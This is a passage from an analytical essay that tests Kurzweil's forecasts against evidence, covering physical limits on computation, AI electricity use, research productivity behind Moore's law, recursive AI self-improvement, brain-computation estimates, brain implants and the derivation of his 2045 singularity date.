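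Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that lose much less energy than ordinary ones. Ho and colleagues leave the technique out of their estimate because it would require substantially redesigned chips. Errors also limit the savings, because a computer that corrects a random error has to get rid of the information about what went wrong.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd asked how fast a computer could be if only the laws of physics constrained it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time gets shorter as its energy increases. A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. By E = mc², one kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows

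2 × 9 × 10¹⁶ / (3.14 × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second

Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could store about 10³¹ bits if it filled one litre. But it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about as much power as the Sun gives off. He considers a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit per atom more plausible. It might perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second, 10²⁵ times as many as an H100. If speed doubled every two years, closing that gap would take about 165 years.

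Lloyd's calculations give little reason to compress a computer into a black hole, although Smart relies on his work to argue that computing will end there. A kilogram squeezed into a black hole performs the same number of operations a second as a kilogram in a litre, because the limit depends only on energy. It stores only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, about a 500-trillionth as much. Its parts communicate faster, which helps with calculations whose steps must be done in order, but it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

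### The 600-year bound

A civilisation could still grow by using more matter, but the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much it could use. Beyond a certain distance, galaxies recede so fast that no signal from them can ever reach us. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate that even if a civilisation sent out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home, it could collect only about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

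A civilization could do more computation with the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool, since the Landauer limit falls with temperature. But an accelerating universe never cools below about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Dividing the available energy by the Landauer limit at that temperature, kT ln 2, gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the whole future.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. They don't show the calculation for this last step, but going from a single bit to 10¹²⁰ takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at 18 months each. If the world's AI chips already perform around 10³⁰ operations a year, roughly 300 doublings remain, or 450 years. The bound also assumes that processing each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, which reversible computing might avoid. When they instead used the quantum speed limit for computers spread across space, they got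 a total about six times smaller.

### More efficient chips, more electricity

Computing's total electricity use has risen even though each computation needs less. Data centres worldwide doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005 and increased it by another 56 per cent by 2010, according to MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011). If their computers followed Koomey's slower trend from 2005 to 2010, they did about six times as much computing in 2010 as in 2005, with about one and a half times the electricity.

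AI has sharpened the contrast. In the last quarter of 2025, AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At full capacity all year, they would use about 260 terawatt-hours. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts demand in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts and says data centres' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. If that continued, capacity would reach about 60 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

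The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, but their computation per watt improves only 1.4-fold, so the power needed for newly added chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate. A dollar spent on AI chips therefore still buys hardware that draws about as much power as before, and electricity use grows with spending.

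A single use of AI still takes little energy. Ostrovsky estimates that answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds, and that AI accounts for only a few per cent of American electricity use. But efficiency gains have gone into larger models and more users instead of lower consumption. He writes that if the trend continues to the end of the decade, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all of American industry in 2025.

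## What sustains the trend: self-reinforcing progress or growing effort?

Chip companies kept Moore's law going by putting ever more research into it. In 2014, doubling chip density every two years took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971. If research had stayed at its 1971 level, density might have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold. AI now does some of the research that improves AI, but a rough estimate from September 2026 suggests that this feedback is still too weak to keep speeding up progress by itself.

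### Targets that fulfil themselves

Kurzweil attributes steady progress to better computers helping engineers design the next ones. Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, thought Moore's law was just "a set of industry expectations and goals", a view that Kurzweil quotes in order to reject it.

Expecting progress can help bring it about. A new generation of chips needs finer printing machines, new materials and new design software at the same time. A supplier has no customers if its product is ready two years early, and a chipmaker that falls two years behind loses sales to rivals. Each company therefore does best to aim for the date the others expect. From the 1990s, the industry published joint roadmaps of these dates.

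Targets can't have started the trend, though, because Nordhaus's data show the cost of computing falling quickly in the twenty years before Gordon Moore first described the doubling in 1965. Targets also can't overcome physical limits. Chip companies had strong reasons to keep raising clock speeds, but speeds levelled off at about 3 gigahertz. The roadmaps may explain why progress was so regular, but they don't explain why the targets were achievable.

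### Learning by making

In 1936, the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that aeroplanes got cheaper to build as a factory built more of them. Wright's law generalises this:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

where B and w are constants that differ between products. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) compares it with a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well for a while.

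The two laws give the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by 20 per cent, and cumulative production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 20 per cent every two years, a constant rate, as under Moore's law. The forecasts differ only when production stops growing exponentially. If a company has made 100 million chips and continues to make 50 million a year, its next doubling takes two years, the second takes four, and the third takes eight. Its costs would fall more and more slowly under Wright's law but keep falling at the old rate under Moore's law.

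Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik tested these laws in 2013 on the cost histories of 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the early part of a history and used it to forecast the rest. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind, according to results quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law's cost forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. Production of most of these technologies had grown roughly exponentially, so the laws were hard to tell apart from the data.

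AI chips also fit Wright's law, but this is weak evidence for the law. The computing power of the chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount a dollar buys has grown about 1.49-fold a year. If cumulative production grew as fast as sales, the price of computing fell by about 26 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. But production here is measured in computing power, so better chips raise both production and the amount of computing a dollar buys. Causation can also run the other way, because people buy more computing when it gets cheaper.

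### Eighteen times the research

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the research behind Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* As their 2017 working paper of the same name explains, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much firms such as IBM and Samsung spent on chips. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result, which they call research effort, is the number of skilled people the money could have hired. It doesn't increase if spending grows only as fast as salaries.

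They assumed that chip density, their measure of output, grew by a steady 35 per cent a year, continuously compounded, which doubles it every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the table is based on the assumption that it rose smoothly between those dates.

| Year | Growth in density per year | Research effort (1971 = 1) | Percentage points of growth per unit of effort |
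|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 35% | 1 | 35 |
| 1981 | 35% | 2.0 | 18 |
| 1991 | 35% | 3.8 | 9 |
| 2001 | 35% | 7.5 | 5 |
| 2014 | 35% | 18 | 2 |

The second column is flat, but the last column shows that a researcher in 2014 contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971.

The size of the rise in research depends on whose research is counted. The narrowest count of the whole industry gives an eightfold rise and the broadest a 26-fold rise. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth. Duplicated work might also explain part of the fall in research productivity. If doubling the number of researchers yields only 1.7 times as many ideas, the fall is about ninefold. If the growth of chip density slowed before 2014, the fall was larger than calculated.

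Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that falling productivity is unsurprising, because the latest doubling starts from a chip that is already millions of times denser. Under Bloom and colleagues' own assumptions, the doubling that began in 2014 would add about three million times as many transistors to a given area as the one that began in 1971, or about 160,000 times as many per researcher. Bloom and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for Kurzweil's law, which promises exponential growth.

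### What a fixed research staff would have achieved

Bloom and colleagues also estimate how quickly the work gets harder. In their equation, A is chip density, S is research effort and α is a constant:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

The larger β is, the faster returns diminish. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while density grew by 35 per cent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore multiplies the effort needed for the next one by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15 per cent.

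We can use this to estimate what would have happened with the research effort of 1971. If S never changes and density starts at 1, the solution after t years is

A = (1 + β × 0.35 × t)^(1/β)

For the 43 years to 2014, this gives (1 + 0.2 × 0.35 × 43)⁵, or about 1,000. Density would have doubled ten times instead of 21.5 times, and by 2014 it would have been growing by only 9 per cent a year. So growing effort accounts for slightly more than half of the doublings. This estimate is rough because it assumes that chips got harder to improve at the same rate throughout.

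The calculation also tests Kurzweil's claim that better tools speed up further progress. Chip designers in 2014 had vastly better computers than in 1971, and any help from those computers should have raised the growth each researcher produced. That growth instead fell 18-fold, so although better tools surely helped, the work got harder faster than the tools improved.

Chips still come closer to Kurzweil's picture than most things people try to improve. For the American economy as a whole, β is about 3.4, so doubling productivity would raise the effort needed for further growth more than tenfold. Bloom and colleagues think chip research expanded so quickly because demand for better chips grew in so many industries. Kurzweil likewise says that success attracts money.

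In the equation, the steady growth rate of density equals the growth rate of effort divided by β. When effort grows by 7 per cent a year, density grows by 35 per cent. If effort grew by only 3 per cent a year, density would eventually grow by 15 per cent a year and take about 4.6 years to double. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run just to stay in the same place.

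### Thorstad's objection and Kurzweil's answer

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses these findings to argue against the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that this idea rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't supported. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, one of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find, and he uses Moore's law as an example. A self-improving machine would have the same problem, because it would use up the easy improvements first.

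He also doubts that more computing power brings a proportionate gain in ability. According to a *Summary* of his paper, transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but computers didn't become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains. But whether a gain is linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. On the usual chess scale, every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds.

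Kurzweil can reply to the first argument that spending on computing grows exponentially in his model, so a finding that chips needed more and more research doesn't contradict the model. The reply works for ordinary exponential growth, which the industry achieved for decades by spending more.

Appealing to rising spending fails as a defence of the double exponential. In Kurzweil's model, constant spending produces exponential growth, and rising spending makes the growth rate itself rise. But the chip industry had to raise spending just to keep growth exponential, and growth would have slowed if spending had stayed constant.

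The reply also fails in the long run, because spending on computing can't outgrow the economy forever. Suppose chip research employs one worker in a thousand, and research effort grows by 7 per cent a year while the workforce grows by 1 per cent. After about 115 years, everyone would be a chip researcher. Spending on AI chips has recently grown much faster, by roughly two-thirds a year. At that rate, spending that started at half a per cent of the world economy would take up the whole economy in less than twelve years, even if the economy grew by 5 per cent a year, so the growth in spending has to slow long before then.

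There are two ways around this limit. Computing could make the whole economy grow faster, which would pay for more research. Or machines could do the research, and research effort would then grow with the supply of computers instead of the supply of people. AI companies are now trying to bring about the second possibility.

### Has AI closed the loop?

The most detailed recent analysis is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists. They examine when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Kurzweil's first feedback would have to achieve something close to this without extra spending.

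Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model needs less computing power in training to reach the same ability. For the ability of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they report that the computing power needed fell 700-fold by 2026. Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They can make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which can help find them. The total feedback is

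(effect of algorithms on new improvements) + (effect of AI ability on new improvements) × (effect of algorithms on AI ability)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates by itself; if it is below 1, progress slows unless someone adds more people or computers. For example, effects of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 give a total of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so progress slows. If AI became more useful in research and the second effect rose to 1.25, the total would be 1.1. By the same measure, the total for chips was about 0.8, which is 1 minus the β of 0.2.

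Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from reported speed-ups among AI engineers that each point has added about 9 per cent to productivity since coding agents appeared. They also think the effect has been getting stronger, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

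These percentages are very uncertain. Two of the economists work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the estimate as "very loose" and a first draft. Also, an engineer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily make twice as many discoveries.

A shortage of something other than ideas, such as computing power, could weaken the feedback. A laboratory with ten times as many AI researchers but the same computers could think of ten times as many experiments without being able to run any more. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for this problem in data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one of their two models, extra researchers can largely make up for a lack of computing power, but in the other, which allows for the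 growing size of leading AI models, they can't.

Rapid progress doesn't by itself show that AI improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the feedback to the spread of an infection, with a reproduction number for improvements. Suppose an improvement of 10 units leads to further improvements of 8, then 6.4, and so on. The reproduction number is 0.8 and the total never exceeds 50, although progress may look fast for a while. At 1.1, the improvements would be 10, 11, 12.1 and so on without limit, but the first few steps would look much like steady progress, so a laboratory could pass the threshold of 1 before anyone noticed.

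### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic has published measurements of how much its AI model, Claude, contributes to the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or worked closely with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, and it did not work entirely by itself in any of the areas measured.

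Anthropic calculated all these figures from its own records, including messages between employees, and outsiders can't yet check them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company has said it will give outside evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its employees have.

The published shares of work that Claude leads or helps with also don't determine how much faster research goes. Suppose that each share of the work takes the same share of the time, and that Claude instantly does the 26 per cent it leads. If everything else takes as long as before, research goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, which is less than a twofold speed-up. But if Claude also halves the time taken by the 64 per cent it helps with, research goes about 2.4 times as fast.

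Human work can then become the bottleneck. Anthropic says Claude writes about 80 per cent of the company's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking it has become the slowest step. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more friction of this kind as the number of AI agents grows, because they will repeat more of each other's work. It expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

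A closed loop in AI research would meet only part of what Kurzweil's law requires. Anthropic's index and the 15 per cent threshold both concern AI development, where much of the progress comes from better software. Cheaper hardware also needs new chip designs, chip-printing machines and factories. To keep computing per dollar growing without adding ever more money and people, AI would have to raise the productivity of chip research faster than the research gets harder.

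## Does a transhuman transition follow from cheaper computation?

Cheaper computation has helped engineers build capable AI, but a transhuman transition doesn't follow from it. The falling price of chips supports only one step of Kurzweil's argument, which runs as follows:

1. A human brain performs a certain number of calculations a second.
2. Machines will match that number at a low price.
3. Machines with a brain's computing power will become as intelligent as people.
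4. People will merge with these machines.
5. Change will then be too fast for unaided humans to follow.

If each step had an 80 per cent chance of being right, given that the steps before it are right, the whole argument would have a 33 per cent chance of being right. A takeover by machines alone could happen even if people never merge with machines by connecting their brains to them.

### How many calculations does a brain perform?

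Kurzweil got his 2001 estimate by multiplying three round numbers:

10¹¹ nerve cells × 10³ connections per cell × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10¹⁶

The number of cells is the most reliable of the three figures, since later counts give about 86 billion. Some estimates of the connections are several times higher than his. The figure of 200 is closer to a maximum rate than an average, because many nerve cells send only about one signal a second. Using one instead of 200 would cut the result to 10¹⁴. But a single signal may count as more than one calculation, which would raise the result again.

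Moravec scaled up from the retina to get his estimate of 10¹³, so he didn't have to count connections, but he had to assume that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the eye. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared several estimation methods. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

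The table shows when $1,000 would buy each amount. The last column starts from the best-value AI chip at the end of 2025 and assumes that computing per dollar keeps growing at its recent rate of 49 per cent a year.

| Estimate | Calculations per second | By Kurzweil's formula | At the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹³ | 2013 | Already reached |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 2019 | 2028 |
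| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2035 |
| Carlsmith, very probably enough | 10²¹ | 2036 | 2062 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 100 million, but the dates by Kurzweil's formula differ by only 23 years. On an exponential, the delay caused by an underestimate is

delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the error)

A hundredfold error takes 6.6 doublings to make up. Kurzweil's delays are short because the doubling time in his formula is less than a year and keeps shrinking.

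| If the brain needs this many times more | Delay according to Kurzweil | Delay at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 years | 12 years |
| 1,000 | 9 years | 17 years |
| 1 million | 17 years | 35 years |
| 1 billion | 24 years | 52 years |

Kurzweil used this reasoning against the physicist Roger Penrose, who suggested that tiny tubes inside nerve cells perform quantum computing. Kurzweil replied that even if the tubes made each cell a thousand times more complex, brain-level hardware would arrive only nine years later. This is a good reply if he has only underestimated how much computation the brain does. It wouldn't help if brains did something that no computer could do, but Kurzweil sees no evidence for that, and argues that engineers could build quantum devices too.

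It is plausible that machines will match a brain cheaply, and by the lowest estimate they already have. The date is much less certain than Kurzweil's formula suggests.

### Why a fast computer isn't automatically intelligent

Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer, performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2013, more than Kurzweil's estimate for a brain. It ran scientific simulations but showed no general intelligence, because nobody had a program that could produce it. This is consistent with Kurzweil's view that brain-level hardware is "necessary but not sufficient".

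Matching the brain's computing power may not be necessary. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to produce each word needs about 200 billion operations to do so. At 50 words a second, that comes to 10¹³ operations a second, a two-thousandth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Such a model can hold a fluent conversation, which the supercomputer Tianhe-2 couldn't do in 2013 with thousands of times as much computing power.

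Cheap computation matters more when engineers train a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. A human brain would take about thirty years to perform that many operations by Kurzweil's estimate, or more than 60,000 years by Moravec's. At the price that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000, machines able to finish this training in a year would have cost about $250 billion. Today's AI would therefore have been unaffordable if prices had not fallen, though no particular price guarantees intelligence.

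### How Kurzweil arrived at 2029

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI, meaning a machine that passes the Turing test, in 2029. By his price formula, $1,000 would buy brain-level hardware in 2023, so the 2029 date depends mainly on when the software is ready. He acknowledged on Edge that whether the software would exist was the more controversial question.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier accused Kurzweil of expecting it to appear like a "deus ex machina", the god who descends at the end of a play to solve everyone's problems. Kurzweil replied, also on Edge, that he had a specific plan to reverse-engineer the human brain. Researchers would scan it in ever finer detail, work out the method each region uses and then program computers with the same methods. His best example was a model of part of the hearing system by the researcher Lloyd Watts. It had five parallel pathways, as the brain does,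 and could locate and identify sounds.

He also pointed to ordinary software. Between 1985 and 2000, speech-recognition programs fell in price from $5,000 to $50, while their vocabularies grew from 1,000 words to 100,000. But the later programs ran on much faster computers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the software itself improved.

The two halves of the 2029 forecast therefore rest on very different evidence. Kurzweil had a century of data on the cost of computing, but only a few successful models of small brain regions from which to predict how quickly scientists would understand the whole brain. His schedule also left no time to turn brain scans into software by 2029. In 2001 he thought the most practical way to capture every important detail was to send billions of blood-cell-sized robots, or nanobots, through the brain's capillaries, and he expected these by around 2030.

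### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this part of the argument in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough without a deep scientific understanding of the mind, and that neuroscience would have to speed up enormously to provide it in time for a singularity by 2045.

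They expected the opposite because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more closely, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, which is that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation between its nerve cells. According to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, breakthroughs also come at irregular intervals, so nobody should expect discoveries to follow a smooth curve as chip prices do.

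AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument premise by premise. The software could come from understanding the brain, copying a brain or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objects that they didn't measure how fast brain science or AI was advancing, or how much progress either still needed. Even slow progress could be enough in 34 years if little more was needed.

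Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He said he wanted to learn how types of nerve cell work and how the brain's modules connect, then use "biologically inspired methods" to speed up AI. He denied wanting to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. But Allen and Greaves had some basis for their reading. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also described copying a particular person's brain into a computer, and said this wouldn't require understanding all of the brain's higher-level processes.

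The economist Robin Hanson, who reported this part of the reply in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, thinks that anyone pessimistic about brain science should consider copying the brain the likelier route. Copying a brain requires knowing how each kind of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not why the cells together produce thought.

Kurzweil's other defence was that the brain's inherited design can't be very complicated. A year earlier, *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) had reported his calculation that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million because so much of it repeats. A genome that small can't specify each of the brain's hundred trillion connections separately, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times.

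This argument is sound about how much information people inherit, but a short recipe can produce something very hard to understand. The formula for the Mandelbrot set fits on one line, yet mathematicians still have open questions about its shape after decades of study. Learning also adds far more information than people inherit. Kurzweil himself says that experience makes a brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design.

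### What happened instead

Allen and Greaves were largely right about neuroscience. No one has a wiring diagram of a human brain, let alone an account of what every region computes. In 2024, researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, with about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. The map took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger than the sample. Another team mapped a complete fruit fly brain that year, with about 140,000 nerve cells.

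AI advanced anyway, as engineers built networks of simple artificial units and trained them on enormous amounts of text. During training, a computer adjusted billions of parameters to make the networks better at predicting the next word. The brain inspired the idea of connected units decades ago, but these networks aren't copies of a brain. The science historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks.

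Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the brain the "most compelling" route to intelligent software, but he also listed trained networks as a route. In 2001 he predicted that by the second decade of the century computers would read and model documents on their own, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. That is a fair description of how companies later trained language models, although researchers still dispute how much the models understand of what they read.

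The complexity brake failed as an argument against AI because Allen and Greaves assumed that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. Training a network requires data, computation and a way to score its answers, but its designers often can't explain how the trained network reaches those answers. The brake may still slow the study of the brain, which matters more for merging people with machines than for building intelligent machines.

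### How close is AI to human level in late 2026?

Whether computers already match human intelligence depends on the test. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was which. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character, but only 36 per cent of the time when it wasn't. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 refers to a much longer and harder conversation. Later in 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

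An AI that performs well in an examination may not be able to do a job on its own. Humans supervised even the quarter of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that outstanding results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, don't establish broad ability, and that strange mistakes don't disprove general intelligence, since a machine's pattern of strengths may be very different from a person's.

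Forecasts also depend heavily on the definition of "human level". In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about two closely related milestones.

| Who | What counts as human level | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047, with a 50% chance |
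| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116, with a 50% chance |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The same group nevertheless put the two milestones 69 years apart. In a similar survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164. The researchers answered before much of the recent progress in AI, so their dates are less informative now than the gap between the two questions. Because the forecasts move by decades when the wording changes, they only weakly support any exact year, including 2029.

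### Merging with machines

Human-level AI could arrive without any change to human bodies. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, defines the singularity as an intelligence explosion, which doesn't require people to merge with machines. Kurzweil's version does, so it needs progress in medicine and neuroscience as well as computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, summarises the 2045 forecast as a claim that advances in AI, neuroscience, nanotechnology and other fields will let people transcend biology and upload their brains.

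In 2001 Kurzweil expected nanobots to scan brains, but also to sit next to the connections between neurons in living brains, replace signals from the senses with those of a virtual world, and eventually expand human memory a trillionfold. He thought visiting a website in 2030 would mean entering such a world. In his 2024 book, he predicts that nanobots will connect the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s.

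Brain implants already exist. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which restore some hearing with about twenty electrodes. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024, and twelve people had one by September 2025. The device has 1,024 electrodes and lets people with paralysis control a computer by thinking about moving. In 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis reported that a man who had lost clear speech to a nerve disease could communicate through an implant with up to 97 per cent accuracy, at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation.

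These treatments restore abilities that most people already have. No implant has given a healthy person better reasoning or a larger memory. Neuralink's device has only one electrode for every 84 million nerve cells in the brain, so reaching one per cell would take about 26 doublings. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of cells researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, 26 doublings would take more than 180 years. If the number doubled every year, they would take until the early 2050s. Useful devices may need far fewer electrodes, since the speech implant works with 256, but Kurzweil's full virtual worlds and new connections throughout the brain would need very many.

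Medical nanorobots are further behind. In 2018 researchers used folded DNA to carry a clotting agent to tumours in mice, and in 2025 a team at ETH Zurich used magnets to steer drug capsules through the blood vessels of pigs and through the fluid around the brain and spinal cord in sheep. Those capsules were a millimetre or two across, more than a hundred times as wide as a red blood cell, and they can't compute, exchange messages or steer themselves. By Kurzweil's 2001 timetable, swarms of far smaller robots that can do all three should be about four years away.

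Heat would also limit how much computing power nanobots could add inside the skull. If ten billion of them used a billionth of a watt each, they would give off 10 watts, half as much as the brain itself. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional silicon, 10 watts would support about 5 × 10¹⁶ simple operations a second, only two or three times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. Any much larger gain would require computers outside the head and a very fast link to them.

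Even a perfect link between brain and computer wouldn't make a merged mind as fast as a machine alone. If the biological part had to do 1 per cent of the steps at its usual speed, the combination could never be more than a hundred times as fast as the brain alone. A company that cared only about speed would do better to leave the brain out. Merger may appeal to people who want to stay involved, but competition encourages it less than it encourages the use of machines alone.

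Kurzweil also worries about whether a person would survive the change. He imagines someone scanning his brain while he sleeps and building a new Ray with all his memories. The old Ray would wake up and conclude that the new one was somebody else. But if surgeons replaced his brain cell by cell, everyone would agree after each operation that he was still Ray, although the final result would match the copy. He doesn't resolve the puzzle. If the copy is somebody else, people who upload their minds would be creating successors rather than merging with machines.

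### Why capable AI wouldn't confirm the fifth epoch

Kurzweil's fifth epoch is the merger of technology with human intelligence. In 2024 he tied its beginning to a machine passing the Turing test, but a machine can pass that test without being connected to a human brain. If one passes in 2029, he will have been right about AI, but that won't show that humans and machines will merge.

Capable AI also fits several theories without epochs. I. J. Good expected machines to improve their own designs, and in Sandberg's linear takeover they overtake people at a constant pace. All these theories predict very capable machines at some point, so we can't tell from the arrival of such machines which theory is correct.

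If Kurzweil's fourth and fifth epochs are to be distinct, the merger of people with machines has to mean something closer than relying on a device, such as machines taking part directly in a person's thinking. People have stored memories outside their heads since they invented writing, which Kurzweil places in the fourth epoch. If that kind of reliance counted as merging, the fifth epoch would have started thousands of years ago. A defender who says the merger has already begun therefore needs more evidence than people's use of phones to remember things and find their way.

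### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045, and whether people could keep up

The date of 2045 comes from a comparison between machines and the whole human race. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s, and that the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new machines would perform

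10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations a second

Ten billion human brains, each performing 10¹⁶ calculations per second, would together perform 10²⁶. The new machines would therefore have a billion times humanity's computing power, and Kurzweil judged that this would transform human life profoundly enough to count as the singularity.

The calculation doesn't justify setting the threshold at a billion times the computing power of all human brains. By the formula in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, a trillion dollars' worth of machines would match that power in about 2026 and exceed it a billionfold in about 2049, so the choice of threshold can move the date by more than twenty years. Actual prices imply a later date still. At the end of 2025, a trillion dollars' worth of average AI chips would have had less than a five-hundredth of his estimate of humanity's computing power. If computing per dollar keeps growing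 by 49 per cent a year, $1,000 will not buy 10²⁶ calculations a second until around 2090.

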